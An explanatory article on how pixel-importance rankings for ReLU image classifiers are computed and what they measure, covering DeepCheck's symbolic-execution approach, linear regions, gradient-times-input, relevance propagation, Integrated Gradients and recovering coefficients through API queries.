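# Ranking the pixels that matter to an image classifier without constraint solving

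## What does it mean to ask which pixels mattered?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "3" or "rooster". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are built by a training procedure that adjusts a large collection of numbers until the labels come out right on example pictures. Nobody writes out the rules they follow. The result can be very accurate, but the label comes with no reason. One common substitute for a reason is an importance ranking, which orders the pixels by their effect on the decision. Computing such a ranking can take little computation, while proving anything about it can take a great deal. But "effect on the decision" must be defined first, because it has several meanings that don't pick out the same pixels.

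### From pixels to a label

The usual small example is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in white on black. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network's input is a list of 784 numbers, for example from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network computes ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class (the digits 0 to 9), and assigns the label with the highest logit. Many networks then apply a softmax, which rescales the logits into probabilities. The softmax keeps their order, so it never changes the label.

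The label depends only on the order of the logits, so the relevant quantity is the gap between two of them. If the logit for 3 is 7.1 and the logit for 8 is 6.4, then 3 has a margin of 0.7 over 8. The label changes when any of 3's margins over the other classes falls below zero. A pixel can raise the logit for 3 a lot without making the label more secure, if it raises the logit for 8 by the same amount.

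An image classifier computes its logits from the pixels through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function used here is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) give a small example with two inputs, 0 and 1, and three neurons. The neurons' sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the layer outputs 1, 0 and 1, and the middle neuron is off. The last layer doesn't apply the ReLU, so its sums are the logits.

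Without the ReLU, the network would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Each pixel would then have one weight per digit, the same for every image, and anyone could read off those weights. The ReLU makes a pixel's effective weight depend on the image, because the image determines which neurons are on.

### Four meanings of "important"

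When a network labels an image 3, calling one of its pixels important can mean four things. It can mean *sensitivity*, that a small change in the pixel's brightness would move the logit for 3. Even a black pixel can have sensitivity, since brightening a dark pixel in the left-hand gap of the 3 starts to close the shape into an 8. It can mean *contribution*, the amount the pixel adds to the score at its current value. A pixel with value 1 and effective weight 0.9 adds 0.9, while a pixel with value 0 adds nothing whatever its weight. It can mean *necessity*, that the network would not label the image 3 without the pixel, for example because painting it black changes the label to 8. It can also mean *sufficiency*, which fits a set of pixels better than a single one. The pixels of the strokes are sufficient if keeping them unchanged keeps the label at 3 whatever values the other pixels take.

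Sensitivity and contribution both concern the score, but they measure different things and can rank inputs in opposite orders. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) illustrates this with the output sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) when both inputs are 0. The slope is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so x₁ is the important input by sensitivity. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the whole output comes from x₂. The two measures also have different units, since sensitivity is output per unit of input and contribution is plain output.

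The difference can look odd in real pictures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A sensitivity map highlights the flower pixels because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise the rooster score, even though yellow flowers are no evidence of a rooster. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a picture of a car to distinguish the question sensitivity answers, "What makes this image more or less a car?", from the question "What makes this image a car?"

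A sensitivity score can also miss a feature that caused the entire change in output. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the function is 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the only input gets a sensitivity score of zero. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate three claims that such a zero might stand for: the slope is zero at this point, the function ignores the feature throughout some neighbourhood of the point, or the function ignores the feature everywhere. Each claim implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it. The cosine at 0 satisfies only the first claim, while the ReLU example at x = 2 satisfies the first two.

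A pixel can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a network classifies an image as a 3 whenever at least one of two particular pixels is white, and both are white in this image. Neither pixel is necessary, because the other is sufficient on its own. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the general point that a sufficient set can fail to be necessary because the pixels outside it also carry important information.

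A picture can't have a missing pixel, so something has to replace any pixel that is removed, and researchers choose different replacements. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, a set of features is sufficient if, with those features fixed and the rest drawn at random from a reference distribution, the average prediction stays within a chosen tolerance of the original. The set is necessary if redrawing only those features brings the average prediction within the same tolerance of what the model gives when everything is random. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines sufficiency as the probability of the label given that a condition holds, and necessity as the probability that the condition holds given the label. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) stays closer to the everyday sense of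 necessity, measuring how often changing a feature alone produces a different output.

These softer versions are easier to estimate, but because they are averages, they allow exceptions. A set of pixels might keep the label at 3 for 99 random fillings out of 100 and lose it on the last, and anyone trying to fool the network will look for that filling. Strict sufficiency rules out such exceptions because the label must stay the same whatever values the other pixels take. A set of pixels proved sufficient in this sense is a verified explanation, and getting one requires more demanding methods than sampling.

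Given all this, it is not surprising that different ranking methods often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where identical orderings would score 1. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two such methods is correct is usually ill-posed, since each is correct only relative to its own assumptions.

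In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) tested this on data generated from a known formula, X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples. The plain gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input) gave X₁, X₂ and X₄ a score of about one in nearly every case. That is the true slope, but it doesn't measure how much each feature added in a particular case. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave scores that varied with the data in the way contributions should. A feature's contribution still depends on the baseline it is measured against. X₂ has an average value of 2, so its average contribution is about 2 measured against zero and about 0 measured against its own mean.

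Something similar happens on MNIST. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares maps made by removing one pixel at a time with maps from Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference image to the real one. The maps differ because, according to the paper, removal captures the effect of each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many pixels acting together.

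So two methods can disagree without either being mistaken. A method can still be bad at measuring what it is meant to measure, but nobody can tell until it is clear what that is.

All four meanings concern the trained network, not the world. Whether a pixel carries information about which digit somebody wrote is a statistical question, which Raskutti and colleagues treat separately. A network may rely heavily on a useless pixel or ignore an informative one.

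### Running a program on symbols

Software testers have a long-standing interest in a related problem: which inputs send a program down which route? One of their tools is symbolic execution, which means running the program on symbols in place of actual values. Here is a small program with two branches, built around a test used in *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025):

```
def check(x):
    y = x * 2
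    if y == 12:
        return "found"
    else:
        return "not found"
```

An ordinary run with x = 5 computes y = 10 and returns "not found", which shows only what happens for 5. In a symbolic run, x stays a letter and y becomes the formula 2x. At the `if`, the analysis follows both branches and records that the first requires 2x = 12 and the second requires 2x ≠ 12. The path condition is the conjunction of all the branch conditions that an input must satisfy to follow a given path. Every input that satisfies it takes that path, so one symbolic run can stand for many real ones, as *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) points out.

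The path condition then goes to a constraint solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of conditions and returns such values if they exist. For the first branch it returns x = 6. Random testing over 32-bit integers would need about four billion tries on average to find that number. If the first branch contained a further test, x < 0, the path condition would become 2x = 12 and x < 0, and the solver would report that no number satisfies it. That result proves that no input reaches the line behind the test, which is much stronger than having tried many inputs without success.

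Concolic execution, a mix of concrete and symbolic execution, runs the program on a real input and tracks the formulas alongside the real values. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) shows how this helps a solver that can't handle multiplication of unknowns. That solver would fail on x = (y × y) mod 50, but if y = 3 in the real run, the condition simplifies to x = 9. More important for ranking pixels, the real values determine every branch, so finding the input's path doesn't require a solver.

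A ReLU returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise, so a ReLU network is a program with one `if` per neuron. A path through that program corresponds to a record of which neurons are on. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues used this observation to build DeepCheck, a tool described in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). DeepCheck ranks an image's pixels using the formula that the network computes along that image's path. A 2019 conference paper by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, extended the approach from digits to text.

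### Why solving is expensive for networks

Each ReLU, like an `if`, can double the number of paths. A tiny network with 30 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰ combinations of on and off, a little over a billion. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many of those combinations can never occur, but a solver has to establish that. Katz and colleagues report that, with the obvious encoding, this growth is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

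A cleverer algorithm probably can't get around this in general. Strict sufficiency, as described before, depends on whether any repainting of the other pixels makes 8 beat 3 while these pixels stay fixed. Checking this is an instance of the standard verification problem of deciding whether some allowed input leads to an output of a specified kind. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which would mean that no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth.

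Their repaired proof starts by guessing whether each ReLU is on or off. This leaves a set of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in the on/off choices.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers often do better. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, puts off splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as it can, and many ReLUs never need splitting. It proved properties of those 300-ReLU networks, while earlier dedicated tools managed perhaps 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Ordinary image classifiers are still much bigger than the networks Reluplex handled.

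Each path can also be hard to solve. *Constraint Solving with Deep Learning for Symbolic Execution* (2020) notes that path conditions grow as a path goes deeper into a program, and that longer conditions are harder to solve. In a network every path is long, since it runs through every neuron and can add an inequality at each. Gopinath and colleagues found that even one path with a single symbolic pixel can strain a modern solver. The inequalities are simple in principle, but the solver has a great deal of text to parse and simplify.

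For one particular image, however, most of this trouble disappears. Running the network on the image shows which ReLUs are on and which are off, so their states don't have to be guessed, and the run gives a formula for each logit. Someone who only wants to rank the pixels can do so from that formula without a solver, in roughly the time it takes to run the network. But a pixel's rank, high or low, doesn't prove whether changing that pixel would change the label. The ranking measures sensitivity or contribution, while the person asking which pixels mattered may well have had necessity or sufficiency in mind. Only experiments can show how well one indicates the other.

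## How does a network's decision become one linear expression?

An image determines which neurons in a ReLU network are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network only multiplies by known weights and adds. In DeepCheck, Gopinath and colleagues use this by rewriting the network as an ordinary program, running it on the image, and recording how each intermediate number depends on the pixels. By the end of the run, they have a linear expression in the pixels for each logit.

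### A neuron as a loop and a branch

In the translated program, every hidden neuron becomes the same few lines of code:

```
val = bias
for j in range(n):
    val += weight[j] * inp[j]
if val > 0:
    out = val
else:
    out = 0
```

Here `bias` is the constant in the neuron's sum, and the `if` implements the ReLU. The program runs these lines for each neuron, layer by layer, and leaves out the `if` in the last layer. The program and the network give the same output on any input.

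DeepCheck's MNIST network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and ten logits. An image's path through the program therefore consists of 30 on/off states, one for each hidden neuron, called its activation pattern.

Once a network is a program, engineers can apply existing tools for ordinary software to it. *NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021), a later project that shares two authors with DeepCheck, translates networks into Java for an existing symbolic execution engine, Symbolic PathFinder. A ten-layer MNIST network labelled 100 images in 0.1 seconds, and its plain Java translation took 0.2 seconds. The same job took 34 seconds in an adapted version of the engine and hadn't finished after an hour in the unmodified version. With a larger network for colour photographs, the plain translation took about 4 seconds and the adapted engine 32 minutes. The translation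 itself therefore adds little time, but a general-purpose engine can add a lot before any solving starts.

### Carrying coefficients through the run

To get from the program to a linear expression, DeepCheck adds a second calculation that runs beside the first. Every neuron now has an array of coefficients as well as a value, with one coefficient for each pixel:

```
val = bias
coef = [0] * 784
for j in range(n):
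    val += weight[j] * inp[j]
    for k in range(784):
        coef[k] += weight[j] * inp_coef[j][k]
if val > 0:
    out, out_coef = val, coef
else:
    out, out_coef = 0, [0] * 784
```

The program starts by giving each pixel an array with a 1 in that pixel's position and 0 everywhere else, so the array for pixel 5 represents 1 times pixel 5. Each neuron then combines the previous layer's arrays using the same weights it applies to that layer's values. If the neuron is on, it passes its combined array forward. If it is off, its output is zero whatever the pixels contribute to its sum, so the program resets all its coefficients to zero.

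As in any concolic run, the real input decides every branch. The coefficients only follow along, so no step needs a solver.

A network with three pixels is small enough to follow by hand. It has three hidden neurons, two classes called A and B, and no biases:

```
h1 = ReLU( x1 + 2*x2 -   x3)
h2 = ReLU(-x1 +   x2 + 2*x3)
h3 = ReLU( x1 -   x2 + 2*x3)

A = 2*h1 +   h2 - h3
B =   h1 + 2*h2 + h3
```

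Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the image is (1, 0.5, 0). Running the instrumented program on it gives:

| | Weighted sum | Output | Coefficients of x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 | (1, 2, −1) |
| h2 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, −1, 2) |
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 | (1, 5, −4) |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | (2, 1, 1) |

The array for A is twice the array for h1 minus the array for h3, since h2 is off. The array for B is the sum of the arrays for h1 and h3. Putting the pixel values back in confirms both results:

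```
A = 1*1 + 5*0.5 - 4*0 = 3.5
B = 2*1 + 1*0.5 + 1*0 = 2.5
```

The network therefore labels the image A, with a margin of 1. The third pixel is black, so it adds nothing to either logit, but its coefficient for A is −4, so brightening it slightly would lower A's score.

### The sum over active paths

Any ReLU network gives an expression of this form. Gopinath and colleagues write the logit for class i as

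```
y_i = C_i0*x_0 + C_i1*x_1 + ... + C_i,n-1*x_n-1 + B_i
```

where C_ij is the coefficient of pixel j and B_i is a constant that comes from the biases. The coefficient also has a direct description in terms of the network's wiring. Take every route from pixel j to logit i that passes only through neurons that are on, multiply the weights along each route, and add up the products:

```
C_ij = sum over active paths from x_j to y_i
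         of the product of the weights on the path
```

In the three-pixel network, the second pixel reaches A along two active paths. The path through h1 gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the path through h3 gives (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the coefficient is 5. The path through h2 would add another 1, but h2 is off.

The instrumented program computes each coefficient as a sum over paths without listing the paths, because it merges all those that arrive at a neuron into one array before moving on. Listing them would be inefficient. In DeepCheck's MNIST network, up to 1,000 paths lead from one pixel to one logit, and every further layer of ten neurons would multiply that number by ten. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026), for example, still uses the path description to build local linear models.

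The formula in DeepCheck's 2018 preprint omits the constant. This doesn't affect a ranking, because the constant doesn't multiply any pixel, but without it the expression usually won't equal the logit. Knauth (2020) gives a toy example in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, using a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and a single output score. At the input (2, 1), three of its five hidden neurons are on, and following the active weights gives coefficients of 1 and 4. These account for 1 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 of the score, which is 8. The remaining 2 is the constant, which comes from the biases.

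Knauth represents switched-off neurons as columns of zeros in the next layer's table of weights. With those columns zeroed, the ReLUs are no longer needed, and the coefficients are the product of the weight tables. If every neuron in some layer is off, that product is zero, so every pixel gets a coefficient of zero and the output is a constant that doesn't depend on the pixels.

### Why the coefficients are the gradient

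The coefficient C_ij equals the partial derivative of logit i with respect to pixel j, the rate at which the logit changes when only that pixel changes. If no neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, a small enough change to a pixel can't switch any neuron on or off, so the same linear expression still gives the logit. Adding a small amount t to x_j therefore adds C_ij × t to the logit, which makes the slope C_ij.

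The chain rule gives the same result. It computes a derivative by multiplying the slopes of the steps along each path from input to output, then adding the products. The slope of a step that multiplies by a weight is the weight itself, and a ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so only the products along active paths remain in the sum.

The equality fails only when some neuron's sum is exactly zero. The ReLU's slope changes from 0 to 1 at that point, so the derivative may not exist. In that case, DeepCheck's program takes the `else` branch and uses 0.

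DeepCheck's three scores, co, abs and coi, are simple functions of the gradient, so its coefficients are not a new measure of importance. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge the connection to existing gradient methods. The program view adds a link between that gradient and an explicit path, with conditions that a solver can later use.

### An older method that counts every path

Ecologists ranked the inputs of neural networks by products of weights long before DeepCheck. One method, named after Julian Olden, multiplies the weight from an input to each hidden neuron by the weight from that neuron to the output, then sums the products over all hidden neurons. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* explains that the method keeps the signs of the weights, so a positive route and a negative route can cancel. Garson's older algorithm uses only absolute values, so it misses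 this cancellation.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true importance of each variable. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the most common one in ecology at the time, did worst.

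Olden's sum has almost the same form as DeepCheck's, but it also includes paths through neurons that are off. For the three-pixel network it gives (0, 6, −2) for A and (0, 3, 5) for B. The first pixel scores zero for both classes, although its coefficients for the image (1, 0.5, 0) are 1 and 2. Olden's scores don't reproduce the logits either. Multiplied by the pixel values and added up, they give 3 for A and 1.5 for B, while the network computes 3.5 and 2.5.

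This is consistent with the good result in the simulations. The ecologists wanted one ranking of the variables for a whole model, and Olden's method is designed to give the same ranking for every input. But a ranking for one image has to leave out the neurons that the image switches off.

### What the forward calculation costs

DeepCheck's instrumented run is a form of automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives by adding steps to a program. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes two main modes. Forward mode computes derivatives alongside the values, from inputs to outputs, as DeepCheck does. Reverse mode runs the program once, stores the intermediate results, and then computes derivatives from an output back to the inputs. Both modes compute derivatives only for the branches the program took.

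On the three-pixel network, a backward pass for A starts with A's weights on the hidden neurons, (2, 1, −1). Since h2 is off, its entry becomes zero, leaving (2, 0, −1). Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives 2 × (1, 2, −1) − (1, −1, 2) = (1, 5, −4), the same coefficients as before. The backward pass needs one number per neuron, its effect on A, while the forward pass needs one number per pixel for every neuron.

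*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives general formulas for the number of multiplications in each direction. For DeepCheck's MNIST network, which has 784 input pixels, they give about 235,000 for the forward calculation and 8,000 for a backward pass from one logit. An ordinary run of the network also takes about 8,000. The forward figure assumes that the program copies the first layer's weights straight into the arrays. Executing the loop literally would add about six million multiplications in that layer, nearly all of them by zero.

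The forward calculation compares slightly better when someone wants the coefficients of all ten logits, because it produces them together, while the backward method needs ten passes, or about 80,000 multiplications. But a ranking for one label needs only one backward pass. Either calculation is quick on a network this small, and the difference matters more as images and networks grow. The backward method does need more memory, because it has to store intermediate results from the forward run.

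Gopinath and colleagues write that any existing gradient method could identify the important pixels. They say they use the coefficients because these are a by-product of the engine they built for generating attacks. The forward calculation makes more sense for that purpose. An attack on one or two pixels must keep every hidden neuron in its current state, so the engine needs an expression for each neuron as well as for the logits. It also needs coefficients only for the pixels under attack, so each array has one or two entries.

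### The region where the expression holds

The expression for A in the three-pixel network is exact for the image (1, 0.5, 0) and for every other image with the same activation pattern. Such a set of images is a linear region. Its boundaries come from the conditions that kept each neuron on or off:

```
 x1 + 2*x2 -   x3 >  0    (h1 on)
-x1 +   x2 + 2*x3 <= 0    (h2 off)
 x1 -   x2 + 2*x3 >  0    (h3 on)
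```

Together, the three inequalities are the path condition for this run. Any image that satisfies them has A = x1 + 5x2 − 4x3 and B = 2x1 + x2 + x3. The condition for h2 uses the coefficients h2 had before they were reset to zero, so a program that computes the region these inequalities define, as well as the ranking, must save those coefficients.

In a deeper network, a later neuron's weighted sum is also a linear expression in the pixels as long as the earlier neurons keep their states, so its on/off condition is another linear inequality. Each inequality restricts the images to one side of a flat boundary. Together, the inequalities define a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any blend of two images with the same activation pattern therefore has that pattern too.

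Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* and use it to build a method called OpenBox. OpenBox computes the same coefficients and constants as the path formula, but also returns the inequalities that define the region. It works for other piecewise linear activation functions too, with one linear formula for each combination of pieces. On DeepCheck's network, it would take about as much computation as the forward calculation.

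Chu and colleagues treat the whole network as a collection of regions, each with its own linear classifier. Their method, OpenBox, goes through the training examples and adds a classifier whenever it finds a new activation pattern, so it doesn't have to list every possible region. In one test, a network with 22 hidden neurons had about four million possible patterns, but its 20,000 training points produced only 266. Another network, which distinguished pictures of ankle boots from bags, had ten hidden neurons and used 78 of 1,024 possible patterns. These networks are very small, so we can't infer much about ordinary image classifiers from these counts.

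They also compared OpenBox with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. Unlike LIME, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly. For about half of the test images, OpenBox gave an image and its nearest neighbour identical coefficients. This consistency follows from the construction, because all images in a region share one expression, and it doesn't show that the coefficients explain the label well.

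*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) organises the same regions differently, by turning a network into a decision tree with a linear description for each activation pattern.

### Recovering coefficients through queries

All of these calculations require the network's weights. A company that offers a classifier online usually keeps the weights private and returns only the class probabilities. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) show in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* that those probabilities are enough to recover the differences between the coefficients of any two classes. Their method, OpenAPI, follows up on OpenBox.

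In a softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities equals the difference between their logits, which is the margin. In the three-pixel network, A gets a probability of about 0.731 and B about 0.269, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1, the margin found earlier. Within a linear region, the margin is also a linear expression, in this case −x1 + 4x2 − 5x3. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown coefficients.

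An image with 784 pixels gives 785 unknowns, one per pixel and a constant. That many independent equations would determine them if all the query points lay in the same region. But someone without the weights can't see where the region ends, and if the points come from several regions, the equations will normally still have a solution, which will be wrong.

OpenAPI adds one more equation as a check. It samples 785 random points from a cube around the image and includes the image itself, which gives 786 equations. If the equations are consistent, their solution is correct with probability 1. If they conflict, OpenAPI halves the size of the cube and samples again. The method needs only ordinary linear algebra, though the work grows with the third power of the number of pixels.

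Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on a ReLU network with 484 hidden neurons. On MNIST it needed an average of 10.8 rounds per image, or roughly 8,500 queries. They computed the true coefficients using OpenBox, with full access to the weights, and OpenAPI's estimates were closer to them than those of any other query-based method they tested. In practice, rounding errors start to matter when the network is almost certain of its label or the cube becomes extremely small, because the probabilities then barely change between queries.

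The queries can recover only the differences between the coefficients of A and B, not the coefficients themselves, because adding the same expression to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This matters little for the label, which depends on the margins between logits.

Recovering a network's coefficients may not require probabilities. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) studies how to extract ReLU networks that return only a label. Its analysis uses a "forward local linear matrix", which holds the same kind of coefficients that DeepCheck computes through the hidden layers. Individual weights are harder to determine than these input-to-output coefficients, because different weights can produce the same function. For example, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves every path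 product from pixel to logit unchanged.

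## How do the coefficients become a ranking?

DeepCheck gives each pixel a score and sorts the pixels from highest to lowest. It takes the coefficients only from the winning class's logit, so for an image labelled 3, it ignores the other nine logits. Gopinath and colleagues call the pixels at the top of the list important. They try three cut-offs, the top 5%, 10% and 30%, or 39, 78 and 235 pixels in a 784-pixel image.

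### Three scores from one expression

The score co is the signed coefficient, and abs is its absolute value. The score coi is the signed coefficient multiplied by the pixel's value in the image.

Both co and abs measure sensitivity. co puts the pixels where extra brightness would raise the winning logit most at the top, and those where it would lower the logit at the bottom. abs ranks pixels by how fast the logit changes, in either direction. The coi score measures contribution, and none of the three scores measures necessity or sufficiency.

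In the three-pixel network, the coefficients for A are (1, 5, −4) and the image is (1, 0.5, 0):

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| co | 1 | 5 | −4 | x2, x1, x3 |
| abs | 1 | 5 | 4 | x2, x3, x1 |
| coi | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | x2, x1, x3 |

The third pixel has a large negative coefficient, so it ranks last under co but second under abs. Under coi it gets zero because it is black.

On a real image, the coi list can have almost nothing in common with the other two. Gopinath and colleagues print the eleven highest-scoring pixels under each score for one picture of a 3. The co and abs lists share seven pixels. The other four on the abs list must have negative coefficients, because otherwise they would also be on the co list. The coi list shares only pixel 434 with either. Pixel 742, which has the largest coefficient, isn't on the coi list. If the numbering runs row by row from the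 top left, pixel 742 is in the second row from the bottom, which is nearly always background in MNIST.

### The same scores under other names

The abs score is the saliency map that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for ranking pixels by their influence on a class score. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, so they approximate it near the image by a linear function and use the absolute values of that function's slopes. (In a ReLU network, this approximation is exact throughout the image's linear region.) For a colour image, they take the largest absolute slope among a pixel's colour channels.

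They expected the high-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained only on labels, not object locations. The result shows that the maps contain information about location, but not that they rank individual pixels correctly.

Physicists use the same idea to rank a classifier's inputs over a whole dataset. In *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification*, Klute, Monsch and colleagues (2026) average the absolute slopes over many examples, and note that this is equivalent to a saliency map when they use only first derivatives. They also compute second derivatives, which measure how pairs of inputs act together. In one toy task, the two inputs were positively correlated in one class and negatively correlated in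 the other. After training, the term for the pair was 0.181, larger than the 0.161 for either input alone. DeepCheck's expression can't contain a term for a pair, because a ReLU network is linear within each region.

The coi score is also known as gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the three-pixel network, setting x2 to zero switches no neuron on or off, and A falls from 3.5 to 1, a drop of 2.5 that matches the coi score exactly. The estimate can be wrong if the change switches a neuron on or off.

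Gopinath and colleagues compare coi to Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, but the formula they give for it is gradient times input. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on the image with its activation on a reference input. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a network with two input features outputs 0.5 on the reference and 0.1 on the actual input, where the gradient is zero because a ReLU is off. Gradient times input gives both features a score of zero, while DeepLIFT divides the difference of −0.4 between them. The two methods agree for a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero reference, as in the three-pixel case.

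### When relevance propagation gives the same answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks quite different from a gradient method. It starts with the whole logit and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron divides the share it receives among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to its sum.

In the three-pixel network, A is 3.5, with 4 coming from h1 and −0.5 from h3. Pixels x1 and x2 each contribute 1 to h1, so its 4 splits into 2 for each. They contribute 1 and −0.5 to h3, a total of 0.5, so its −0.5 splits into −1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. Adding each pixel's shares gives the coi scores, which are 1 for x1, 2.5 for x2 and 0 for x3.

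*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that ε-LRP, the standard form of LRP, is gradient times input with the slope at each neuron replaced by the ratio of output to input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the two methods give the same result in every ReLU network. The proof includes the biases in each neuron's sum and assumes that ε, a small number added to avoid dividing by nearly zero, is negligible. With the sigmoid, another activation function, the ratio and the slope differ, and ε-LRP failed to give meaningful maps in the paper's tests.

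LRP also has variants that don't match coi even in a ReLU network. Koenen and Wright describe one that gives positive and negative contributions different weights. If it keeps only the positive contributions, h1 receives all of A's 3.5 and passes 1.75 to each of the first two pixels. The two pixels then tie, although coi puts x2 well ahead.

### How integrated gradients differ

The coi score uses the slope at the image alone. Integrated Gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the average slope along a straight line from a reference image, called the baseline, to the actual one. It multiplies this average by the difference between the pixel's two values:

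```
IG_j = (x_j - base_j) * average slope for pixel j along the line
```

In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope at x = 2 is 0, so coi is 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated Gradients instead uses the average slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The input therefore gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

In the three-pixel network, the two methods agree if the baseline is black. Dimming the whole image by a common factor multiplies every neuron's sum by that factor, so no neuron switches until the image is completely black, and the slopes stay the same along the line. The same is true of any ReLU network without biases. With biases, neurons can switch along the way, and the two methods can give different scores. Integrated Gradients also needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per image, while coi needs one.

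### Adding the scores up

The coi scores and the constant from the biases add up exactly to the logit:

```
logit = coi_1 + coi_2 + ... + coi_784 + constant
```

This is the linear expression with the pixel values filled in. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves the property for ReLU networks, with or without biases. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses it to represent each class's logit as a row of pixel contributions plus one entry for the biases. In its numerical check, the rows matched the logits up to rounding error. The match requires switching off dropout, a training technique that disables random neurons, because otherwise each pass runs a slightly different network.

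Because of this property, coi scores are meaningful as amounts, not just as an order. For example, x2 supplies 2.5 of A's 3.5. But the constant may make up a large share of the logit, and a ranking of pixels leaves it out. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the expression is 0 × x + 1, which gives the correct sum but explains little, because the input's score is 0 and the constant accounts for the whole output.

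The full-gradient method deals with this by dividing the constant among the neurons' biases and adding each share to the map. That works in convolutional networks, where a hidden neuron corresponds to a place in the image. But a hidden neuron in DeepCheck's MNIST network receives all 784 pixels, so its share has no obvious place on the map.

### The trouble with scoring only the winning logit

All three scores describe the logit for A, but the label depends on whether A beats B. The margin's coefficients, A's minus B's, are (−1, 4, −5), and the scores change accordingly:

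| Score on the margin | x1 | x2 | x3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| co | −1 | 4 | −5 | x2, x1, x3 |
| abs | 1 | 4 | 5 | x3, x2, x1 |
| coi | −1 | 2 | 0 | x2, x3, x1 |

The third pixel moves above the second under abs because brightening it lowers A's logit and raises B's. The first pixel now counts against A because it adds 1 to A's logit but 2 to B's. In a score based on A alone, it would appear to support A, even though it makes that label less secure.

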